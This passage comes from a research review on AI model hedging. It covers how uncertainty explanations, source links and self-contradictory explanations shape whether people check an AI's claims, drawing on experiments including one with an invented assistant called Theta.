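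| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

Explaining the uncertainty did not significantly change people's use of the verdicts, their confidence in their decisions or their trust in the AI. The percentage seems to have mattered more. Across the three groups, people used 63% of verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty.

Poor explanations may be part of the reason. One explanation was for a claim that a windmill can never produce as much energy as it took to build. The AI had judged this false with "31% certainty", but if that were an ordinary probability, the claim would probably be true. The explanation listed one contradiction that raised the AI's certainty and two similarities in wording that lowered it. A participant called some of the explanations "very contradictory". A plain sentence such as "the two studies I found disagree" might work better, but the experiment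 didn't test one.

Both kinds of explanation reduced the share of people who opened all the evidence, but those who read less didn't rely on significantly more wrong verdicts. Perhaps the explanations summarized the documents well enough, or people often needed only one document. People still checked far more than in most studies. The evidence was one click away and checking was the whole task, which probably explains why only three of the 208 people never opened any.

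### Sources and contradictions

Readers may also look for signs of error that the assistant didn't intend as a warning. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions about surprising facts, with answers from an invented AI called Theta, half of them correct. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

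| | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

When Theta gave no explanation or sources, people agreed with its wrong answers more than its right ones, because the researchers had chosen facts that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a good hedge should.

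However, most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. In the 2024 medical experiment, people also left the AI's links unopened on most questions. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and even they usually gave Theta's wrong answer.

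Links can give people who don't open them a reason not to check the answer. Several participants said the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Adding links to a bare wrong answer also raised participants' average confidence in their own answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, even though fewer participants agreed with Theta.

Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, more than two-thirds of South America's population was said to live in Brazil, but the figures given were 213 million people out of 430 million, or about half. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance and on only three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the gap. The contradictions were also easy to spot because each was within a short paragraph,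 and fewer readers would probably notice one between two distant paragraphs. An assistant that detected such a contradiction could point it out.

### When a hedge leads to checking, and when it replaces it

Yazan and colleagues found that people differ widely in how readily they check. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) suggests that checking may be a routine people follow separately from how much they trust a chatbot. The fact-checking experiment gives this idea some support. People who trusted the AI less used the evidence more, but differences in trust accounted for only about 8% of the variation. A hedge may therefore prompt more checking by making it easy than by making the assistant seem less trustworthy.

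A hedge is most likely to prompt readers to check when it identifies a particular claim and the evidence is easy to reach. Readers are more likely to rely on the hedge instead of checking when it comes with what looks like a finished assessment, such as a diagram that weighs the arguments or an explanation that seems complete. Hedging some claims can also make the unhedged ones look reliable.

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, two of them wrong, and the assistant hedges three claims, including one of the wrong ones. A reader who checks only the hedged claims finds one mistake. Checking three claims at random would find 0.6 mistakes on average, so the hedges help a reader who would otherwise have done that. A reader who would otherwise have checked all ten saves seven checks but misses the other wrong claim, which looks more reliable because other claims are hedged and it isn't. Mei and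 colleagues recommend that systems make clear what they have and haven't checked. In the ibuprofen answer, the assistant could add that it has looked up the daily limit but not the effect on lisinopril.
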